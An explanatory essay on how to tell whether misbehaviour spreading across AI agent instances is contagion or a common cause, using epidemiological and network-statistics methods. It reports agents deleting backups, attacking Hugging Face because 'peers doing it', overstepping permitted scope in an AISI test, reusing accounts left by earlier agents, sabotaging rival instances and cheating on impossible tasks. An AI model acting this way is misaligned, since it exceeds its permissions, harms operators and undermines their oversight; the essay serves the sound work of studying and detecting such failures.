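# Telling Contagion Between AI Instances from a Common Cause

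## What does it mean for misbehavior to spread between AI instances?

Companies run many AI agents at once, often as copies of one model. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands and edit files, then reads the results and picks its next step. When several copies misbehave in the same way, the behavior may have spread from one copy to another (contagion), or something they all share may have produced it in each one separately (a common cause). Doctors face the same question when a dozen wedding guests fall ill. One guest may have infected the rest, or they may all have eaten the same bad fish.

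Suppose a software company runs ten copies of a coding agent, each on its own machine with its own bug to fix. Every machine has a directory called /backups, and one afternoon all ten copies delete it without being asked. Perhaps the company added a line about clearing out stale files to the agents' standing instructions at noon, and each copy separately judged the backups stale. Or perhaps one copy deleted its backups to free some disk space, wrote "clear /backups first, it fixes the build" in a notes file that all ten can read, and the other nine followed the note.

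The ten copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output, but different contexts. A copy's context is the text it is working from at a given moment: its instructions, its task, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. An instance is one running copy with its own context and task, and a fleet is all the instances that one operator runs over the same period. Nothing copy A does in ordinary use changes the weights, so A can affect B only through what B reads or through the tools and systems B uses. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accordingly takes the single agent session as its unit. A session can slide into unsafe behavior and recover while the weights stay fixed.

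A channel is anything that carries information from one instance to another. Messages are the obvious kind, but shared files, caches and public web pages also count, and an operator may not know that a channel exists. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and found that one could read newly created data from the other over a shared network. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that the path was open but not whether an agent would find it. Exposure occurs when an instance actually reads or receives something that another instance produced. Adoption occurs when an exposed instance takes up the behavior. Spontaneous onset is misbehavior that begins without exposure to a misbehaving instance.

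### A claim about what would have happened

Parents often ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) list six reasons why a boy named Ian might jump if his friend Joey did. For example, Joey may inspire him, the two may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. We can tell contagion from the other explanations by imagining that somebody restrains Joey. This would tend to keep Ian from jumping if there is contagion, and would have no effect on him otherwise.

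Contagion between instances is the same sort of claim. To say that copy B caught the deletion from copy A is to say that B would not have deleted its backups had A behaved differently. Statisticians write such claims as potential outcomes. Let Y_B be 1 if B deletes its backups and 0 if it does not, and let Y_B(y_A) stand for the value that Y_B would take if someone had reached in and set A's behavior to y_A, leaving everything else alone. Contagion from A to B then means:

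Y_B(1) = 1 and Y_B(0) = 0

A common cause needs a second slot in the brackets. Let u be 1 when the shared factor is present (the noon change to the instructions, say) and 0 when it is absent. The pattern for a common cause is:

Y_B(0, 1) = Y_B(1, 1) = 1 and Y_B(0, 0) = Y_B(1, 0) = 0

The same holds for A with the roles reversed. A's behavior no longer affects whether B deletes. If we restrained A, B would still delete, but if we withdrew the new instructions, neither would.

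Copies of one model readily produce this second pattern. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The story title is the clearer example, since agents in different runs had no evident way to copy one another.

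The notation needs some changes before anyone can use it on a real fleet, starting with a time for each outcome. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion as the effect of one person's outcome at an earlier time on another person's outcome at a later one. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, add that the time steps must be short enough that timing differences within a step don't affect transmission. Daily steps are short enough for flu, but an agent can read a note and act on it in seconds, so hourly logs would probably be too coarse. Data from a single moment, such as a six o'clock check that finds ten missing directories, cannot identify contagion as a causal process, a point that *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) makes in general terms.

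A language model samples its output, so the same copy in the same situation may delete its backups on one run and not on the next. Y_B(0) and Y_B(1) therefore become probabilities. An instance's susceptibility is the probability that it misbehaves given a particular trigger or exposure. Suppose a copy deletes its backups 5% of the time without reading A's note and 60% of the time after reading it. On average, 60 of every 100 copies that read the note delete their backups, and 5 of those 60 would have done so anyway, assuming the note never prevents a deletion. The probability that A's note caused any one of those 60 deletions is therefore 11 in 12, and logic cannot turn that probability into a certainty.

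The invented figures are plausible. Wu and colleagues put agents through 20 scenarios in each of several conditions. On ordinary tasks, agents on four model services did harm in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers inserted an unsafe, half-finished piece of work into an agent's history and told it to continue, agents did harm in 40–95% of cases. With one run per scenario, 5% is a single failure, so the experiment can't measure how rarely agents start misbehaving unprompted. A modified model also wrote the unsafe histories to order, and the notes agents leave each other in ordinary use may be less persuasive. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that an agent that seldom starts misbehaving may often join in.

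The simple test can fail when more than one instance could have spread the misbehavior. Suppose that A and C both wrote the note. If A had behaved differently, B would still have read C's version and deleted its backups, so by the simple test A did not cause the deletion. By the same reasoning, neither did C, even though B caught the behavior from at least one of them. Ogburn observes that a counterfactual that names one contact and leaves out the others is not well defined, and that most studies of contagion in social networks have overlooked this. The remedy is to define B's behavior as a function of every other instance's behavior, Y_B(y_A, y_C, …), and to ask what B would have done if none of the others had misbehaved.

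### Four ways for one instance to cause another's misbehavior

The definition doesn't specify how A makes the difference. One way is imitation, in which B learns what A did and takes it as a reason to do the same. For example, B might find A's commands in a shared log and treat the deletion as normal practice. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 justified continuing with the words "peers doing it".

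Instruction is more direct. B may follow an instruction such as "Clear /backups first" without knowing whether A ever did so itself. In practice, instruction and imitation are hard to separate. Wu and colleagues compared a plain request to do harm with the same objective presented as inherited, half-finished work. The rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points higher with the inherited work, depending on the model. Because the inherited version differed in several ways at once (the earlier reasoning, the evidence already gathered, an action waiting to run), the comparison can't show which of them caused the increase.

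A can also give B the means to misbehave. B might have been trying to delete the backups all along but lacked the permissions until A left an administrator password in a shared configuration file. Something like this happened during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

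Unlike the other routes, provocation doesn't require an idea to pass from one instance to another. Suppose the ten machines share one pool of storage. A fills the pool with test data, and B runs out of room and deletes its backups. Anthropic tested a more hostile case with three instances of one model. Each was told to migrate the same Python program to a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. The instances soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. Each act of sabotage depended on what another instance had done, which is enough to meet the counterfactual test.

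Not everyone would call all of this contagion. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses "misalignment contagion" for small shifts in behavior that pass from model to model and may compound across a large system. Ogburn and VanderWeele study interference, the statistical term for one unit's treatment affecting another unit's outcome, and use "contagion" only for effects that pass through the first person's own outcome. If a nutritionist improves one person's diet and a relative in the same house then adopts it, the diet has spread by contagion. If the relative's cholesterol falls because there is healthier food in the house, that is direct interference, since the first person's cholesterol did not affect the relative's. Under this definition, a stray password is not contagious. A wider definition, in which any act or text of A's can count, seems more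 useful to an operator, who mostly wants to know whether stopping A would have kept B from misbehaving.

### Spread through a changed environment

A and B need never exchange a message. A can alter something in their common surroundings, and B can come upon it later.

AI Digest runs a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, four of the agents were organizing an event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) attributes their persistence largely to the file, because every agent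 that found it took its existence as proof that the list was real. The agents also had a group chat and long-term memories, so the false belief probably didn't spread through the file alone. Identical weights can't explain why the agents shared the belief, because they ran on different companies' models.

Whether such a file is a common cause or a route for contagion depends on who wrote it. Suppose ten copies delete /backups, and their shared notes file contains the line "clear /backups first, it fixes the build". If an engineer wrote the line, the file is a common cause, and restraining any one copy would not stop the other nine. If copy A wrote it, restraining A would have kept the line out of the file, so the other nine deletions are contagion. The text and each copy's response to it may be identical in both cases, and only the file's history differs. For this reason, Reid and colleagues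 want shared files to carry a record of who created them and on what evidence.

Whether misbehavior spread by contagion depends on which two copies are being compared. Suppose nine copies read a note written by another copy, A, and delete their backups because of it. This is contagion from A to each reader. There is no contagion between two of the readers, B and C, because C would have deleted its backups whatever B did. Their shared exposure to A's note is the common cause of both deletions.

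Anderson instead distinguishes "agent-agent spread" from "environment-agent spread", which covers any feature of a common environment that triggers misbehavior in agents. This is a sensible way to sort hazards, but it puts the engineer's note and A's note in the same class, even though they call for different remedies.

### Mixed cases

Real incidents will often involve both contagion and a common cause. In the earlier example, suppose the noon change of instructions leads three of the ten copies to delete their backups unprompted. Those three write notes, and the other seven, which would have ignored the new instructions, read the notes and delete theirs too. Without the change there would be no deletions, so it accounts for all ten. Without the notes there would be three, so contagion accounts for seven. The shares add up to more than the whole because seven of the deletions needed both.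 Subtracting contagion's share from 100% therefore won't necessarily give the common cause's share.

In a large fleet, misbehavior can start without a flawed update. If each decision has a small probability p of starting it spontaneously, the probability that it starts at least once in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at one in ten thousand and ten thousand decisions, that is about 63%. Wu and colleagues, who give the general form of this calculation, note that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, in which case the decisions are no longer independent. For example, a bad prompt raises p for every instance at once.

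The AISI test looks like such a mixture. The institute ran its challenge 122 times and found agents acting outside the permitted scope in 10 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, which is a shared trigger. But some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed, and some used accounts that an earlier agent had left. We can't tell from a count of bad runs whether those later agents would have overstepped without the accounts.

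A common cause can also create the contact. Ogburn imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running, and who both gain weight over the year. Pat gains first, so it looks as if Lee caught it from Pat, but the injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain. This is homophily, the tendency of similar units to be connected, which makes them behave alike without influencing one another. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone cannot in general distinguish homophily from contagion. AI agents can sort themselves in the same way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, in the Hugging Face incident, the agents that looked for a way to cheat and so noticed one another usually had impossible tasks. Anderson suspects that agents that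 got that far were already easier to sway. If so, a high rate of misbehavior among the agents in contact overstates the effect of the contact, though that effect may still be large.

An investigator with ten missing directories can use timestamps to check whether the deletions came all at once after the noon change or one after another following the first note. Access logs can show which copies opened the notes file before deleting anything and which never opened it. If one copy's typing error appears in another's commands, that suggests copying. With a full trajectory, the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results, the investigator can attempt to rerun copy B from just before it read the note, with the note removed. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing Y_B(0), and doctors have no equivalent. The investigator can also run an experiment on a fresh fleet,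 randomly assigning which copies see the note.

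## Why can correlated failures alone not settle the question?

Suppose a company runs a separate fleet of AI instances for each of several hundred customers and counts the unauthorized deletions in each fleet over a month. Most fleets have none, but a few have five or six. Chance alone would rarely produce so many in one fleet. One deletion may have led to the next, but a cause shared by the instances in that fleet could produce the same pattern.

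Epidemiologists used to reason this way about households. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, objected that many of them had judged how infectious a disease was from the number of homes with several cases, without working out what else could produce that number. Each case may raise the chance of another, which is true contagion. But if some households were more susceptible from the start, cases will cluster even if nobody infects anybody. Statisticians later called this apparent contagion. Greenwood and Yule expected real outbreaks to involve both.

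The puzzle also arises with factory accidents, where the cases are grouped by worker instead of by household. Greenwood and Yule had five weeks of records for about 650 women who made six-inch artillery shells. Of these, 447 had no accidents and 26 had three or more. If every woman had accidents independently and at the same constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, which predicts 406 women with no accidents and only 8 with three or more. Chance alone, with equal risk for every woman, is therefore a poor explanation for the counts.

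### Two derivations of one distribution

Greenwood and Yule got a much better fit by supposing that the women differed. Each woman has accidents at her own constant rate λ, so her number of accidents in time t is Poisson with mean λt. The rates vary from woman to woman according to a gamma distribution, a flexible, lopsided curve over the positive numbers:

f(λ) = c^r λ^(r−1) e^(−cλ) / Γ(r)

Here r and c are positive constants that set the shape and scale of the curve, the average rate is r/c, and Γ(r) makes the total probability equal 1. To find the probability that a randomly chosen woman has k accidents, we average the Poisson probability over all the possible rates:

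P(k) = ∫ [e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!] f(λ) dλ = [r(r+1)…(r+k−1) / k!] × [c/(c+t)]^r × [t/(c+t)]^k

This is the negative binomial distribution, which predicts that 442 of the shell workers would have no accidents and 21 would have three or more. Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma curve for convenience and said no objective evidence favored it over other lopsided curves.

In this account, no accident has any effect on a later one. The same formula follows from the opposite assumption, as Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, explains. The mathematician George Pólya had imagined an urn of black and white balls. After each draw, the ball goes back with some extra balls of the same color, so every white ball makes another white ball more likely. The version in continuous time is the Pólya process, which Ove Lundberg applied to accident and sickness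 statistics. Everyone starts out identical, and a person who has had k accidents by time t has the next one at the rate:

(r + k) / (c + t)

Each accident adds to the numerator and so raises the risk of another. Time without accidents adds to the denominator and lowers it. Now let P_k(t) be the probability of having had exactly k accidents by time t. It grows when people with k − 1 accidents have another, and shrinks when people with k accidents have another:

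P_k′(t) = [(r+k−1)/(c+t)] P_(k−1)(t) − [(r+k)/(c+t)] P_k(t)

For k = 0, the equation has only the loss term, and its solution is P_0(t) = [c/(c+t)]^r. Putting this into the equation for k = 1, then that result into the equation for k = 2, and so on, gives the negative binomial distribution again, with the same r and c.

In Feller's football example, the number of goals per game has a "contagious" distribution, perhaps because each goal makes the next more likely or because some teams are better than others. He guessed that a mixture of the two would usually come nearest the truth. He concluded that a good fit to any of the distributions then in use could not show that a phenomenon was contagious.

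### Why more of the same data cannot help

For the Pólya process, even the exact times of the failures, which counts leave out, don't distinguish contagion from a common cause.

Suppose a foreman believes that workers have different fixed accident rates but doesn't know whose rate is whose. He starts by assigning everyone the average, r/c, then raises his estimate for a worker after each accident and lowers it with each week without one. If he does the arithmetic correctly, his estimate after k accidents in time t is exactly (r + k)/(c + t). The accident records look the same whether accidents change only the foreman's estimate, as they do with fixed rates, or the worker's actual risk, as they do in the Pólya process.

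The algebra confirms this for the whole history of events. Suppose a worker has k accidents, at particular times, in a period of length T. With fixed but unequal rates, the probability density of exactly that history is:

∫ λ^k e^(−λT) f(λ) dλ = c^r × r(r+1)…(r+k−1) / (c+T)^(r+k)

For the Pólya process, we multiply the rates at which the k accidents occurred by the probability of no accidents in between. The factors that contain the individual times cancel, leaving the same expression. The timing of the accidents makes no difference in either account, so exact accident times for a million workers would be no more useful than a table of counts for telling the two accounts apart. *Modeling Spatial Overdispersion with the Generalized Waring Process* (2017) credits this result about event times to papers by Cane from the 1970s.

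The two accounts do imply different results if someone intervenes. The shell workers' figures give roughly r = 1 and c = 2, with five weeks as the unit of time. Suppose new machine guards had prevented three accidents at the end of the five weeks. In the Pólya process, each prevented accident prevents a further (T − t)/(c + t) accidents on average between time t and a later time T. Over the next ten weeks that is two-thirds of an accident each, so the guards would prevent two more accidents on average. If the women instead had different fixed accident rates, preventing the first three accidents would not prevent any later ones.

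Accurate prediction doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (Bates and Neyman, 1952) describes employers who screened out workers with past accidents and attempts to set insurance premiums by people's records. These practices make sense under either account. With the same rough figures, a woman who had three accidents in the five weeks faces four times the future risk of a woman who had none, whether the accidents created that risk or only revealed it. Similarly, a company that can predict this month's worst fleets from last month's list has learned very little about why they are bad.

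This equivalence is exact only for a particular kind of contagion. Rockhold and Kilpatrick (1981), in *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, studied a simpler process in which each illness adds a fixed amount to a person's risk and time doesn't reduce it. The counts are still negative binomial, but more illnesses occur in the second half of the period than in the first, which doesn't happen when rates are fixed. In simulations of 1,000 patients, tests that used this difference had false alarm rates close to the intended 5% in most cases. However, Rockhold and Kilpatrick acknowledge that the same tests cannot tell the Pólya process from fixed differences between people. Timing therefore helps only if the investigator knows something about how the effect of one failure on the next fades, and nobody has much idea how quickly a bad note in a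 shared file loses its influence.

### Looking at groups and friends

Accident records say nothing about who influenced whom. It seems natural to bring in that information, starting with the groups people belong to.

Manski (1993) showed why this often fails and called the difficulty the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which one moves the other. Similarly, an individual may follow the average behavior of a group, but the individuals' behavior also determines that average.

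A numerical example shows how complete the confusion can be. Several fleets contain a mixture of possible and impossible tasks. Let x be 1 if an instance has an impossible task and 0 if not, and let y be its chance of cheating. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of x and y in its fleet. In one world, instances imitate their fleet:

y = 0.05 + 0.5ȳ + 0.2x

In another there is no imitation, but the managers who hand out impossible tasks also tend to write careless instructions, so everyone in their fleets cheats more:

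y = 0.10 + 0.2x̄ + 0.2x

Averaging the first equation over a fleet gives ȳ = 0.10 + 0.4x̄. Substituting this back into the first equation gives the second. The two worlds therefore produce identical data in every fleet, but telling instances to ignore one another would reduce cheating in only one of the worlds.

Manski's problem concerns the average of a group. A map of individual friendships contains more information, but Shalizi and Thomas's result about homophily holds even with such a map. Their argument uses a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Let X_A and X_B be hidden traits of two individuals, A and B, and let L record whether there is a link between them. If the traits affect both behavior and the forming of links, then the diagram contains this path:

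A's earlier behavior ← X_A → L ← X_B → B's later behavior

No arrow on the path runs from A's behavior to B's. L is a collider, a common effect of the traits X_A and X_B. These traits may be independent in the whole population, but anyone who studies only linked pairs has selected on L, and among linked pairs the traits are correlated. A's earlier behavior is then evidence about X_A, which is evidence about X_B and so about what B will do.

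For example, suppose half of all agents have impossible tasks. These agents cheat 50% of the time, and the rest cheat 5% of the time. No agent influences another. Two agents come into contact with probability 0.4 if they have the same kind of task and 0.1 if they don't. Among pairs in contact, an agent goes on to cheat 39% of the time if its partner has already cheated and 23% of the time if its partner has not. This difference is entirely spurious. Among pairs chosen at random, an agent would cheat about 28% of the time whether or not its partner had.

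Shalizi and Thomas show that the confounding path stays open even if the investigator adjusts for both individuals' earlier behavior, adds a third individual to the diagram, or assumes that every relationship is linear. Past behavior is a poor stand-in for hidden traits because a trait can be present before it affects behavior. In September, Ogburn's injured runners, Pat and Lee, may still weigh what they always did, but both may gain weight by spring because of their injuries.

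Contagion can also look like a common cause. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people have a fixed trait that doesn't affect their choices. They choose at random and then copy their neighbors, who mostly share their trait. The trait soon predicts the choice, and the association can even reverse during a single run. In a fleet, an operator might find that copies on a new model version delete their backups and copies on the old version don't. The new version may be the cause, but if each version has its own notes file, one bad note in the new version's file would produce the same split. That note could just as easily have appeared in the old version's file.

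### The obesity dispute

These arguments became prominent because of *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007), which followed 12,067 people connected with the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health survey in Massachusetts. A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if a friend became obese in the same interval (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%). When the two named each other as friends, the increase was 171%.

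Christakis and Fowler knew that friends might gain weight together for reasons other than influence, so they looked at friendships that ran one way, where Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat. A shared cause, such as a new fast food restaurant, should affect both of them equally. If Lee's weight predicts Pat's better than Pat's predicts Lee's, that suggests Pat is following Lee. The Framingham data had this asymmetry, with no significant effect on people in Lee's position.

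But similarity can be asymmetric too. Ogburn imagines that Pat names Lee because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee attends a support group and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury, so Pat's closest match has a closer match than Pat. Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people, in which nobody influenced anybody. People tended to know others like themselves, and they preferred to name acquaintances near the middle of the range. The asymmetry that was supposed to indicate influence appeared in about 77% of the networks, compared with the roughly half expected without any bias.

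Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied methods like those of the obesity study to American teenagers and looked for the spread of acne, headaches and height. All three appeared to spread. The odds of having acne were 1.62 times as high for teenagers whose friend had it (confidence interval 0.91–2.89), and the odds of having headaches were 1.47 times as high (0.93–2.33). When they adjusted for the teenagers' surroundings, the effects shrank and none was statistically significant. The acne and headache results were weak even before adjustment, since both intervals include 1, which would mean no association. Headaches might also really spread between friends. Height is stronger evidence of a flaw in the method, because friends are unlikely to affect each other's height. The study weakens the evidence that obesity is contagious but doesn't show that it isn't, because a method that gives false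 positives can also detect real contagion.

In a later review of their research, Christakis and Fowler set out the assumptions behind their methods and pointed to supporting results from other data, including experiments. They didn't claim that their work was conclusive. The experiments are probably the best part of this reply, because randomly assigning people to one another prevents hidden traits from influencing who is linked to whom.

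### A lower bound on influence

An investigator may need to show only that an influence is greater than zero, not exactly how strong it is. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2013) describes a way to do this even when the traits behind both the friendship and the behavior are entirely hidden.

Suppose we check two agents, A and B, at four moments and write 1 if an agent is misbehaving and 0 if it isn't. Assume that an agent's chance of starting or stopping misbehavior depends on its hidden traits but doesn't change over time. The sequences 0100 and 0010 both start at 0, and both contain one step from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. An agent that ignores its neighbors must therefore produce them equally often, whatever its traits.

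Among linked pairs in which A's sequence is 0100, B's sequence should be 0010 as often as 0100 if A has no influence. If B tends to copy A one step later, 0010 will be more common than 0100. Homophily can't produce this difference, because it affects which agents form a pair but not the order of B's good and bad moments.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan combine many comparisons of this kind and use a computer to find the smallest influence that fits the data. One of their measures has an expected value of zero if there is no influence. If B copies A with probability δ and otherwise acts at random, the measure averages −3δ/16, so with enough data even a weak influence will show up. This is consistent with Shalizi and Thomas, because they allowed the effect of a hidden trait to vary over time, while the bound depends on the assumption that habits stay constant.

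The method passed two tests on simulated data. It found no significant influence in a version of the network where the asymmetry argument had wrongly indicated influence, and it easily detected influence in the copying model. Ver Steeg and Galstyan then applied it to the Framingham data, scoring people by whether their body mass index had risen by more than the median since the last survey. They ruled out, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that homophily alone explained the pattern among friends.

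That is evidence for Christakis and Fowler's side, but the method assumes that no outside event affects both friends. Comparing people with the median removes a change that affects everyone equally, but not the effect of a restaurant opening in one neighborhood. For smoking, no combination of homophily and contagion, however strong, could account for the data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan suspect that changes in smoking laws led friends to cut down at the same time.

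The assumption of constant habits is a serious limitation for AI agents. If an operator changes the standing instructions at noon, every agent's chance of misbehaving changes at once. The bound is therefore most useful for periods when the operator changed nothing, which an operator can identify much more easily than a sociologist can.

### What an operator's logs can add

Studies of people can only account for characteristics that someone recorded. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among instant messenger users, in which people were matched on 46 recorded characteristics. The effect of any characteristic missing from that list could still be mistaken for contagion. An operator of AI agents may have a record of each agent's model version, full instructions and task, and of every document it opened. Copies with the same weights also lack the unrecorded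 upbringings and tastes that differ between people.

This is useful because an investigator can close the path through hidden traits by measuring the right ones. In the impossible-task example, the operator can look only at agents with impossible tasks. These agents cheat half the time whether or not their partner has cheated, so the spurious 16 points disappear.

Shalizi and Thomas note that, to separate contagion from a common cause, it is enough to measure either the traits that affect behavior or the traits that affect who is linked to whom. Nobody can list everything that might lead a language model to delete a directory, but the operator may know exactly why two agents share a notes file. If a scheduler groups jobs by customer and time of day, comparing agents with the same customer and time of day keeps the grouping from being mistaken for contagion. This stops working once agents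 find one another on their own. An agent may look for other agents' notes because it is already inclined to take a shortcut, and its log will record the search but perhaps not the inclination.

Other causes can stay hidden even when the log is very detailed. An operator who rents a model over the internet may see its name but not changes the provider makes to its hidden instructions or filters. A log may record the address of a web page but not what the page contained when the agents read it. Sometimes the log contains the crucial fact, but nobody has recognized it. For example, a log may include the full text of a task without marking the task as impossible, and an investigator who doesn't think of that possibility can't adjust for it. An unrecorded channel causes the opposite error. If two agents can communicate through a cache that nobody monitors, contagion between them will look like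 a coincidence or a common cause.

Adjusting for a cause also requires agents that differ in it. If all ten copies received the new instructions at noon, there is no copy without them to compare against. The previous day's copies had the old instructions, but they also had different tasks and web content, which could themselves explain a difference in failures.

An investigator can also adjust for too much. Suppose copy B reads A's note, writes "I should clear the backups first" in its plan, and does so. If the investigator compares B only with other copies that wrote the same plan, reading the note will appear to have made no difference, because the note had its effect through the plan. The investigator can safely hold constant only what was in B's context before it read the note. Even then, two agents are unlikely to have the same context after an hour of work, so the investigator has to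 decide which differences to ignore, and correlations in the logs can't show that the decision was right.

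## How does sharing the same weights make both explanations likely at once?

Suppose an investigator learns that the ten agents that deleted their backups were all copies of one model. This makes both a common cause and contagion more likely. Copies tend to react alike to the same instruction, and they also tend to react alike to the same note, so a note that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists both dangers: similar agents can respond in the same way to common information, and they can pass errors through a network. If identical weights make each explanation ten times as likely, the odds between the two don't change.

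### A model with three numbers

Let a be the probability that an instance starts misbehaving spontaneously, b the probability that an exposed instance adopts the behavior, and k the number of other instances that read what a misbehaving one writes. Each case then causes about bk more, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. If bk is below 1, outbreaks die out, and a fleet of N instances ends up with about Na/(1 − bk) cases. If bk is above 1, cases multiply until there are no more instances to affect.

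Take 1,000 agents with a = 0.5%, b = 60% and k = 3, all invented figures. About five agents start on their own. Each causes 1.8 more cases on average, so the next rounds bring about 9, 16 and 29 cases. Growth slows as more of the notes reach agents that are already misbehaving. If contacts are random, the final fraction of the fleet that misbehaves, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − (1 − a)e^(−bkz)

An agent stays unaffected only if it doesn't start spontaneously, which has probability 1 − a, and no note persuades it. Agents receive an average of bkz notes that would persuade them, so the chance of receiving none is e^(−bkz). The solution is z = 0.735, or about 735 agents, of which 5 started spontaneously and 730 followed. A single spontaneous case has about a 10% chance of setting off only a short chain, but with around five such cases, the fleet has only about a 1% chance of avoiding a large outbreak.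 If each agent's notes reached one reader instead of three, there would be 12 or 13 cases in total.

An operator who tests agents one at a time measures a and learns nothing about b. The same tests can also miss a common cause. Suppose the agents have no contact and a still averages 0.5% over many days. If the copies failed independently, about five would fail each day. But if they all react the same way to some rare instruction, there could be no failures for 146 days and 735 on the next. The average would still be five a day, but the bad day would have as many cases as the outbreak did.

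### How often copies fail together without contact

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) gave language models a record of the opening of a game and asked which of two hinting conventions each player was using. Four copies of a model read the same record without any contact with one another, so their shared mistakes can't have come from contagion. When one copy misread a player who had received a hint, the other three all misread that player too 41% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 78% for Claude Opus 5.5.

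A single copy of Opus misread 11% of these players, compared with 32% for GPT-5.4-mini. But the chance that three copies all misread the same player was still 9% for Opus, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4-mini. If the copies' errors had been independent, those chances would have been 0.15% and 3.4%.

Copies' errors cluster because some players are much harder to read than others. Let p be the chance that a copy misreads a particular player. Three copies all misread that player with probability p³. If p is 10% for every player, all three fail on 0.1% of players. If instead p is 100% for one player in ten and zero for the rest, a single copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three fail on 10% of players. The same reasoning applies to Greenwood and Yule's shell workers, some of whom were more prone to accidents than others. In this experiment, the better model made fewer errors, but they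 were more tightly clustered, and an investigator could easily mistake that clustering for contagion.

Different models share errors too, though usually fewer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Even at 0.59, the average of 30 answers is worth only about 1.65 independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared models from the same family, such as different sizes of one developer's model, with models from different families. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity showed error correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8%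 of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, so choosing a model from another family gave very little protection.

Much of this overlap comes from the evidence that the models share. When four different Claude models read the same Hanabi record, all three observers of a player were wrong at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% if their errors had been independent. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on increasingly corrupted evidence, and the number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 103 and then 122. Models sometimes err together because they share a convention. In one chemistry problem described in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models reached the same wrong number because they all gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

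*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated panels of three reviewers who decide by majority whether to allow an action. When the reviewers relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were three different models. With separate sources of evidence, the figure was 6.7%. The simulation had these failure rates programmed in and ran no real models, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

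Correlations between pairs can also make a fleet-wide failure look more suspicious than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models in its pool were wrong together on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. The simplest way to measure that correlation overstates the gap, but an operator who relied on it would think a simultaneous failure far too rare to be a coincidence and might look for a channel that doesn't exist.

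### The beta-factor and cascading failures

Engineers who design nuclear plants have a long-established way to allow for shared failures. A backup pump is less useful than it looks if one flood can disable it along with the main pump. The beta-factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that disable its twin as well. If each pump fails with probability Q, both fail with probability of about:

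βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose Q is one in a thousand. With no shared causes, both pumps fail one time in a million. With β at 10%, both fail about one time in ten thousand, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes. For physical equipment, engineers commonly assume a β of 10% or less. The 78% for copies of Opus 5.5 is roughly a β, although it comes from a card game and not from misbehavior. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a similar model, in which agents all succeed or fail together with probability ρ and otherwise err independently.

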